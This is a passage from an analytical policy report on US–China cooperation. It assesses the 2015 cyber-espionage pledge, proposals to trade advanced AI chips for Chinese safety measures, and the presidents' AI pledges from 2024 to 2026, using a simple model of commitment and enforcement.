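If $h$ is 12, Beijing has to believe that a breach would bring sanctions at least half the time. A successful threat requires the United States to give up very little, which is a large advantage over offering chips. However, $h$ includes only harm that depends on whether China keeps its word. If Washington punishes China for other reasons even when China complies, Washington has less left to threaten. Also, $r$ will be low if nobody can establish that a breach took place.

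### What the presidents promised

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two countries agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the use of hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies or industries. They also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious hacking, hold high-level talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

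The promise did not cover spying for governments, so hacking a defence contractor, or a company whose products have both military and civilian uses, could be consistent with it. Lin (2018) explains in *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* that Washington accepted such a large exception because it, like China, wanted to remain free to take intellectual property for purposes other than helping companies compete. American agencies had broken into the networks of Huawei and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, according to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018).

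The text set no penalty and named nobody to decide whether a government had broken it. China soon made similar promises to Britain, Australia, Canada and the G20. It may have seen some benefit in the rule, or expected the wording to restrict it little.

### How far hacking fell

In June 2016, FireEye published a review of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) since early 2013. American organisations suffered 182 of them, and the other 80 were spread over 25 countries. More than 70 compromises were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A compromise that lasted several months was probably counted in each of those months.

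*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story carried by Fortune, reported a 90% fall in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its pledge. But those two years began in June 2014, fifteen months before China made the pledge, and FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. FireEye also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. A comparison starting in September 2015 would credit the agreement with a much smaller fall.

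FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the fall. Its figures still have serious limits:

- They come from FireEye's own customers and investigations, so they depend on who hired it and where.
- The last few months are probably too low, because FireEye could not include break-ins that nobody had noticed by June 2016.
- They cover every kind of intrusion, including spying on governments, while the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage.

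The hacking of companies did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data on navigation software at an American technology company until March 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not see them take anything. Another group prepared to copy a European consultancy's files about technology used in American military projects, spying that the agreement arguably allowed.

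### What American officials found later

The US government's later findings seem contradictory, partly because they address different questions. In March 2018, the trade investigation that Donald Trump used to justify tariffs on China found that Beijing "continues its policy and practice" of hacking American firms for commercial secrets, as The Strategist reported. The investigation concerned whether the theft was continuing, and an administration that wanted tariffs had a reason to stress that it was. Four months later, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) also reported continuing activity, but "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. Most of the operations detected against private industry targeted defence contractors or IT and communications firms.

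Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, went further in November 2018 and said that China was clearly "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he didn't think the agreement had been a mistake. The Hill's *NSA official* quotes him as saying that it had "a marked effect on how the Chinese were behaving". A month later, the Justice Department charged two members of a hacking group known as APT10 and said that their work violated the 2015 promise. The security company CrowdStrike then reported that the slowdown seemed to have reversed during 2018, according to The Star's *China abandons cybersecurity truce with US, report says* (2019).

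APT10's methods also show why the number of break-ins became a poorer measure of theft. The group broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and could then reach those firms' data. The Strategist put the number of potential victims in the thousands. A few such break-ins could do as much damage as many of the older kind, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean that China stole less.

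### Why the hacking fell, and why it came back

Hacking began to decline before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started the decline. American pressure fits the dates better, since hacking began to fall around the time of the May 2014 indictments. The threat of sanctions came too late to explain that fall, because Obama did not sign the order until April 2015, but it does explain Meng's trip and why Beijing conceded just before a summit.

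China's internal reforms may also explain part of the decline. Xi was bringing the military's hacking units under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. The crackdown was under way by 2013, although the biggest reform, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015. FireEye found no coordinated change among the groups that stayed active, which is evidence against a single order from the top. One of these groups used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016.

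The rise in Chinese hacking of other countries doesn't settle whether diplomacy caused the lull in the United States. The security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal and Laskai point to a similar rise in Southeast Asia and infer that the lull depended on diplomacy. But a military that was turning from commercial theft to security would also have taken more interest in its neighbours.

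The least flattering explanation for Washington is that China kept hacking but was caught less often. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to move the work from the PLA's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and then took diplomatic credit for the change. If so, the United States held back sanctions in return for something China was about to do anyway. The later indictments fit this account, since American officials tied APT10 to the ministry. Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though. American intelligence agencies, which can see more than FireEye, still found less hacking in 2018 than before the deal, although they too could count only what they detected.

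Most likely, exposure, indictments and Xi's reforms reduced the easily detected hacking from mid-2014, and the threat of sanctions then secured China's promise. That promise probably helped keep the volume down for two or three years, while more skilled hackers took over some of the work.

Segal and Laskai think the trade war may have ended the lull. By 2018 the Trump administration was imposing tariffs, restricting Chinese investment and shutting out Chinese telecommunications companies, so Beijing may have seen little to gain from keeping the agreement. In the model, $h$ had shrunk because China was already facing much of the punishment whether or not it complied. This can't be the whole explanation either, since APT10 was already running widespread operations in 2017, before most of those measures.

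### Why "intent" made a breach hard to prove

To show that China had broken the promise, the United States had to establish that someone stole business secrets by hacking, that the Chinese government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. Investigators can often establish the theft, but establishing its purpose depends on knowing what happens to the data afterwards, which the victim usually can't see. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which could serve military, security and economic ends equally well.

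The word "knowingly" was also a problem, because a government can work through contractors and deny responsibility. The clearest case involved Boyusec, a nominally private company in Guangzhou that seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security. In 2017, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Boyusec with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of GPS equipment. The prosecutors stressed that the Trimble technology had no military applications, which countered the most obvious defence, that the hacking was military espionage.

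The public argument against APT10 was less direct. As evidence of the hackers' purpose, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* cites the fact that many of the victims worked in industries that Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan had singled out for growth. Several of those industries also matter to the military. It is harder to think of a military reason for hacking the packaging companies that were also among the victims, but a commercial motive is still an inference.

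In 2018, informed Americans and Australians disagreed about whether China was in breach. The Strategist found fairly limited evidence in April of intrusions that blatantly broke the terms. In July, Lin warned that some of the continuing espionage might not be forbidden. By November, Joyce was sure that China was in breach, but he still described sanctions as something Washington might do. Without an agreed way to judge breaches, no particular event obliged the United States to carry out its threat, and Beijing had reason to think that $r$ was low. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that the agreement was unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

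A stricter text might have produced no agreement, because both governments wanted the exception for national security. Still, a ban on using AI models for a forbidden purpose would run into the same difficulty as the 2015 wording, while a ban on publishing the models' parameters would largely avoid it.

### The talks and the hotline

The follow-up talks began well. At the first meeting, in December 2015, the two sides agreed on what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They also planned a joint exercise. They met again in June 2016. At the third meeting, that December, they welcomed the launch of the hotline, more than 14 months after the summit. At that pace, the incident channel agreed in September 2026 would open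 around the end of 2027.

The schedule had already begun to slip. The presidents had promised two meetings a year, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) recommended one. In October 2017 the Trump administration made the subject part of a broader dialogue that also covered drugs, fugitives and deportations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) reports that both sides reaffirmed the 2015 promise and the hotline, and hoped to meet again in 2018. That second meeting seems not to have taken place.

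Military talks did worse, partly because of the pressure that had produced the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* reported that the PLA was reluctant to discuss cyberspace with the American military because it was still angry about the 2014 indictments. The promise to help with investigations also did poorly. When the United States charged another five Chinese hackers in 2020, Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen said that ideally he would be thanking the Chinese police for their cooperation. Instead, he accused the Communist Party of making China safe for hackers who served its goals.

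## Advanced chips in return for safety measures: Geneva 2024 and after

In 2015 Washington secured a promise by threatening sanctions. In the most discussed deal on AI, the United States would instead relax its export controls on chips in return for safety measures by China. The idea dates from the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It looks less promising now than it did then, because Beijing has been turning away many of the chips that Washington is willing to sell, and Washington won't sell the ones that Beijing would probably value more.

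### What happened in Geneva

The two governments agree on who attended the Geneva meeting. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to the White House (2024), and the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, co-chaired the meeting. His delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

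The Americans wanted the Geneva talks to address the technical risks of AI. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, quoted a US official who said beforehand that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was open to a channel for discussing them. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, expected Beijing to prefer a conversation about developing AI together, but the US official had said that the meeting would not be about that.

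In its statement afterwards, Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, but it did not mention chips. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs, both sides presented their views on AI's risks and how to govern them. The ministry added that China had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI.

People who attended describe a worse meeting. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. *MAD problem* (2026), which also relies on unnamed people, reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. Center gave a milder account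 on the record, in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", and he did not mention a condition about chips.

China's complaint about the controls is documented, but the reported ultimatum comes from unnamed sources. The ultimatum is also hard to reconcile with the Chinese account, although "presenting views" may only mean that each side read out a prepared text. Six months later, Xi Jinping affirmed human control of nuclear weapons even though the US had announced no relief on chips. Chinese officials most likely used the Geneva meeting to press for chips and had little interest in extreme risks, whether or not they set a formal condition. None of these accounts describes an actual offer, with a number of chips and a list of safety measures.

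Americans who dealt with the Chinese side disagree about the reason for this lack of interest. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that loss of control seemed abstract to them given how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Chinese officials were so unaware of the risks. If Sullivan is right, safety measures were worth little to China in 2024, but if Remler is right, China was understating their value and the United States would have conceded too much by accepting its terms.

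### What the two sides would exchange

The smallest American concession would be access to Nvidia's H200, a chip introduced in 2023 that China may already buy under licence. Larger concessions would be access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, permission to rent large amounts of computing power abroad, or easier access to the parts and machines China needs to make its own chips. Beijing seems to have asked for something like the last of these. In August 2025 the Financial Times, cited by KRDO, reported that China wanted looser controls on a critical component of AI chips as part of a trade deal.

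China's side of the exchange is vaguer. The Diplomat suggested just after Geneva that China could earn access to hardware by putting substantial resources into safety, for example by having teams attack its models to find weaknesses. China would then use much of the extra computing power for testing, which would worry Washington less than using it to build stronger models. But nothing would stop China from using the same chips to train its next model once the tests are finished.

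A more modest request would be for Chinese companies to publish their safety test results. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. Publication alone would not show whether the tests were any good. A limit on open-weight releases would be easier to check, but China would want far more in return.

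In the earlier example, trading chips for a rule on biological testing could work only if the United States lost no more than 1.5 units of value for each unit China gained. H200s might meet this condition. David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser, said that one aim of selling them was to take market share from Huawei, so some officials may think the United States loses nothing by the sales. Blackwell chips are less likely to meet it, because they would do more to help Chinese companies catch up.

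### Chips delivered and promises kept

The United States can't take chips back once they are in China, but China can abandon a safety commitment at any time. Suppose Washington delivers chips worth 7 to China in one shipment and China drops the testing rule the next day. China gains 7 instead of the 1 it would have gained by complying, and the United States gets nothing in return.

Staged deliveries are the obvious remedy. Say the United States sends chips worth $p$ to China every quarter, and keeping the rule for a quarter leaves China worse off by 6 before it counts the chips. If China drops the rule, Washington notices before the next delivery and sends nothing more. Let $d$ be the probability, as Beijing sees it, that the next delivery arrives if China complies. By complying throughout, China can expect to gain $(p - 6)/(1 - d)$ in total. By taking one delivery and dropping the rule,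 it gains $p$. Complying is at least as good when

$$d \cdot p \ge 6$$

If each chip delivery is worth 7 to China, Beijing has to be about 86% sure that the next one will come. If each is worth 9, Beijing has to be only 67% sure, but the United States then gains nothing from the deal if supplying the chips harms it as much as it benefits China.

Beijing has little reason to be that sure. Washington kept the H200 out of China until December 2025 and then agreed to license it. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping it, even though the company already had approvals. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips, so a president who meant to keep his word might not be able to. The value of each delivery will also fall as China's own chips improve. Washington may not notice within a quarter that Chinese companies have stopped taking their tests seriously. If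 China had to act before receiving its chips, the United States would be safer, but China would risk doing the work and not getting the chips.

Washington could withdraw rented computing power much more easily than it could recall exported chips. Under the rule of 16 November, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power from controlled chips, and this can apply to chips already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H200s. Washington could license access for Chinese companies that met a safety condition and withdraw it from those that stopped meeting it. China would keep any model trained in the meantime but would lose the rented computing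 power for training the next one.

The legal basis for offering remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. The more serious difficulty is that Beijing already blocks some purchases of Nvidia chips because it fears American leverage, and access that Washington can switch off gives the United States more leverage than chips already in China. China will therefore give less in return for remote access than for the chips themselves.

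Washington has not tried to attach safety conditions to the licences it already issues. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main terms for the H200. Exports must not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and they incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country. None of these terms concerns the safety of the models the buyers build.

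### Can safety be bought?

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment both favour talks with China but oppose offering it advanced chips in return for safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024. The main reason, according to Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), is that making advanced AI safe is a complicated problem that keeps changing. Progress therefore depends on a lasting desire to solve it, which a government making a half-hearted concession won't have. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips.

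This is a strong argument about testing. Testers who want to find dangers will keep inventing new tests as models change, but those who only want to satisfy a foreign government can repeat the ones their model passes. Good work done for pay is usually done for a buyer who can judge it, and Washington mostly couldn't judge the testing. The argument is much weaker for commitments that take no skill or enthusiasm, such as keeping a model's parameters off the internet, which a reluctant company can do as well as a willing one.

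The best argument for offering chips is that Chinese companies are short of computing power. Remler says that leaders of China's top AI laboratories have complained openly about the shortage, and that some have said they may never catch up with their American competitors. Few other offers would be worth as much to them. Washington has also been loosening its controls for money. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which, as Fortune (2025) put it, made the controls "something like a bargaining chip". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, called the later H200 decision a concession that set a bad precedent for future negotiations (FDD (2025)). If the United States is going to make such concessions anyway, it could ask for safety measures as well as a share of the revenue.

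Washington would give up very little by setting such a condition, but for the same reason the condition might not achieve much. If Beijing believes that the United States wants to sell the chips for its own purposes, it can refuse the condition and wait. Sacks made this easier for Beijing by explaining publicly that the sales were meant to hurt Huawei.

Others would give up the controls because they think the controls don't work. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in The New York Times in April 2026 that the controls had failed and that the two countries should make a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. One of his reasons, according to a summary of his essay, *Op-Ed* (2026), was that Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres.

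If Mallaby is right that the controls hardly restrict China, the United States would lose little by lifting them, but China would also gain little and so have little reason to offer safety measures in return. Lifting the controls could benefit China substantially at little loss to the United States only if they hampered Chinese companies without making the United States safer. The complaints about scarce computing power suggest that the controls have had a real effect, and the November rule targets the loophole Mallaby described.

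The effect may not last, though. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the Biden-era controls greatly accelerated China's drive for technological self-reliance. If China will eventually make enough good chips of its own, the US can get more in return for easing the controls now than it can in five years. This prospect seems to merit more attention than the claim that the controls have already failed.

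### How the price has moved

In 2024 China wanted relief from chip export controls, and the United States refused to discuss it. In December 2025 Trump offered some relief by allowing H200 sales to China. Within days, Sacks said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors (Eastland 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and considered limiting imports for companies that didn't also buy Chinese chips.

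By mid-May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms* reported that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May, according to House committee figures released in November and reported in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

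Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers, and it also dislikes the American terms. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that sending the chips through the United States for testing had raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that Beijing could see agreeing to the revenue share as accepting Washington's authority over its supply chain. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they still called chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity in AI talks. They expected step-by-step consultations on particular issues rather than a single large relaxation of the controls.

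Chips were not on the public agenda of the Beijing summit that month. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing's reduced urgency. The presidents may still have discussed chips in private. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the controls were "not a major topic", while Trump first said that the H200 hadn't come up, then said that it had. In September, Greer said that export controls were not part of the proposed AI talks, Khaama Press reported. The Biden administration had taken much the same position before Geneva, but this time the two governments went on to announce an incident channel.

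Sales picked up in the autumn, though by how much is unclear. In mid-September Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed H200s, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). But Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At that rate it would sell $9.6 billion a year, close to the $10 billion that Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated for the H200 if China accepted it. The $2.4 billion may include other chips, and one quarter is too little to establish a trend, but the figure is hard to reconcile with Scott Bessent's remark on 20 November about a "paucity of orders".

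Chinese companies evidently want more H200s than their government will let in. The Financial Express reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, and gave no reason.

This matters for a deal because the Chinese government, not Alibaba or Tencent, would have to promise the safety measures. Its refusals suggest that it values self-sufficiency more than H200s, though it might be holding out for better chips or terms. Either way, the US would not get much from Beijing at the moment by offering an H200 licence.

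The rule of 16 November could change this, because it restricts access to rented chips that Chinese companies were already using. Before, Washington could hardly ask for safety measures in return for access that the companies could get without its permission. Now it can offer to restore that access, though there is no sign that the administration intends to. Bessent said on 20 November that remote access had been curtailed and that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

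The administration may, however, have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a conflict with Beijing. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If so, the United States made a concession on chips for the sake of good relations and got no safety measure in return.

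Beijing reached the Shenzhen agreement on military AI three days after the rule came out, without first insisting on chip relief, but that agreement required little sacrifice.

### Tariffs and rare earths

Tariff cuts have some advantages over chips. They don't help China train stronger models, and the United States can reimpose the tariffs if China breaks the deal. The two governments have already agreed to set up a "Board of Trade" to pick non-strategic goods for lower tariffs. China could offer rare earths and other critical minerals in return for American safety measures, and could likewise cut the supply again if the United States broke the deal.

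Such an exchange would be easy to arrange, because the same people handle both subjects. When Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, they discussed tariffs and minerals as well as the plan for reporting AI incidents. But a safety agreement that depends on a trade agreement also fails if the trade agreement does. Suppose the safety part would have a 90% chance of surviving a year by itself, and the trade part 80%. If the two risks are independent, linking the parts lowers the safety part's chance to 72%. The trade truce in force in September was due to expire in November.

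Keeping the subjects apart would not fully protect the safety talks either. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded after Geneva that nobody could completely separate AI from the rest of the US–China relationship. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, gives the example of August 2022, when China suspended talks on climate change, military matters and law enforcement because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. None of those talks was part of a bargain over Taiwan. A safety measure that China had agreed to in return for lower tariffs would be more vulnerable, because China would have an obvious reason to drop it as soon as the tariffs went back up.

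## Leaders' pledges from 2024 to 2026, and how to tell whether they have substance

The presidents of the United States and China have made pledges about AI at four meetings since November 2024. No public evidence shows that either government gave anything up because of these pledges. The September 2026 pledge has the most substance, because the two governments published nearly the same text and set a month for the next talks. Neither government has published a text of the understanding on military AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it is the most demanding of the four pledges or the emptiest.

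### Five questions

Five questions help to show whether an announced agreement has any substance:

1. Does it require anything that one of the parties would not do anyway?
2. Do both parties define its terms in the same way?
3. Could anyone tell if a party broke it?
4. Have the parties assigned officials, dates and money to it?
5. Would breaking it cost anything?

The first question matters most, and a good record of compliance doesn't answer it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states often choose to sign treaties that require little of them. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though they rarely punish each other for breaches, and who had concluded that enforcement matters less than people assume. Downs and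 his colleagues called a treaty deep if it made states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their view, the temptation to cheat grows with depth, so deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

Pledges that require nothing new can make a compliance rate misleading. Suppose two governments make 20 pledges and keep 18, for a compliance rate of 90%. If 17 of the 20 required nothing new and were all kept, the governments kept only one of the three that required something new.

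In the simple model, a pledge has no depth when $c - b$ is zero or less, and it gets deeper as $c - b$ rises.

A shallow pledge can still become useful later. Neither government seems to want to let AI launch nuclear weapons today, but one might be tempted if faster missiles left its leaders only a minute or two to respond. A rule they adopted when it was easy to keep might then restrain them, although it would matter a great deal whether a breach could be detected and punished.

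### Lima, November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to address the risks of AI systems. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently.

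China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), which included the sentence on nuclear weapons but left out the clauses on AI risks and military AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both clauses. The Chinese and American versions then matched almost clause for clause.

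However, neither government defined "human control". An AI system could read satellite data, report incoming missiles and recommend a counterattack, with a president given four minutes to approve it. The president would make the decision, but the system would largely determine it. The statement leaves open whether this is acceptable, and this situation is a more realistic danger than a computer that launches missiles by itself.

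The pledge required nothing new of the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI couldn't reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in this area.

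It is harder to say how much the pledge required of China. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that it took "a year of grinding diplomacy". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that Beijing had been reluctant, and noted that the sentence on nuclear weapons came last in the main body of the Chinese readout. When a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to endorse a conference document from Seoul that contained a similar rule, he wouldn't speculate about what had changed.

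China was probably reluctant because it disliked discussing its nuclear forces with the United States or wanted something in return. The pledge may instead have restricted something China wanted to do, but there is no sign that it planned to automate a launch.

The pledge does badly on the other questions. Nuclear command systems are among the most secret things a country has, so neither side could easily detect a breach. The presidents named no officials to work on the subject, no date for a meeting and no penalty for a breach. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

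### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI, but the two sides described the talks differently. China announced the agreement on 19 May, four days after the summit, in response to a journalist's question. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue and that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. He gave no agenda or date.

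Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted the talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors, was much more specific. AI Safety in China reported that he listed the talks among the summit's three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks, but that Beijing did not confirm this timing. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a broader agenda than Bessent's.

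The same was true of the summit's main slogan. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed to have achieved "stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". On AI, the ambiguity let Bessent promise Americans protection from terrorists while Guo made no commitments that Chinese companies might dislike.

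The talks seem to have started at Bessent's meeting with He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the summit and well past Bessent's eight-week timeline. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about AI, with no details.

The May agreement to talk committed neither side to much, but it was a change for the US government, which had not wanted safety talks in 2025. Judged by the five questions, it was hardly more than an intention, with no shared agenda and a timetable announced by only one side.

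### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

After the September summit, each government published its own account of the outcomes. The White House's fact sheet, whose wording appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), contains the same two items in nearly the same words, except that it calls the technology AI and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

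The difference in name is odd, because the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement, and its official English version uses the old term throughout. China may have agreed only out of politeness to a host who likes the new name. But "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so a hacking incident caused by today's models might not count as an SI incident. Washington evidently doesn't intend such a narrow reading, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could still use it as an excuse.

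The lack of a clear definition of "incident" is a bigger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel would be a real commitment if governments had to report incidents they would rather hide, but it would commit them to very little if each could decide for itself what to report.

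The fact sheet is much more exact on other subjects than on AI. It commits China to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, and it puts the planned tariff cuts at $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI items contain no comparable number, and neither government's text names an official to run the dialogue or a budget for it. However, both AI items appear in the Chinese list, while the coal promise does not.

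The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Before the summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, had told readers to treat it as a "maintenance check" on the two sides' promises from May.

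Trump had lowered expectations hours before the talks, writing of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). A dialogue and a telephone line are consistent with that position.

### Shenzhen, November 2026: an understanding with no text

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the presidents met. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

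A rule that humans must make any military decision is much stricter than a rule that humans must decide to launch major operations. Suppose a commander orders an attack at nine in the morning and releases drones that choose their own targets until noon. The attack satisfies the looser rule because a person launched it, but it breaks the stricter one because the drones decided what to hit. The stricter rule would also forbid equipment that navies already have, since some ships' guns can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The looser rule would change almost nothing, because no military is known to let software start a major operation.

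The official Chinese account doesn't make clear which rule Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said nearly the same at the July conference in Shanghai and again in Washington. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own view and reported no reply from Trump and no mention of military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent had described.

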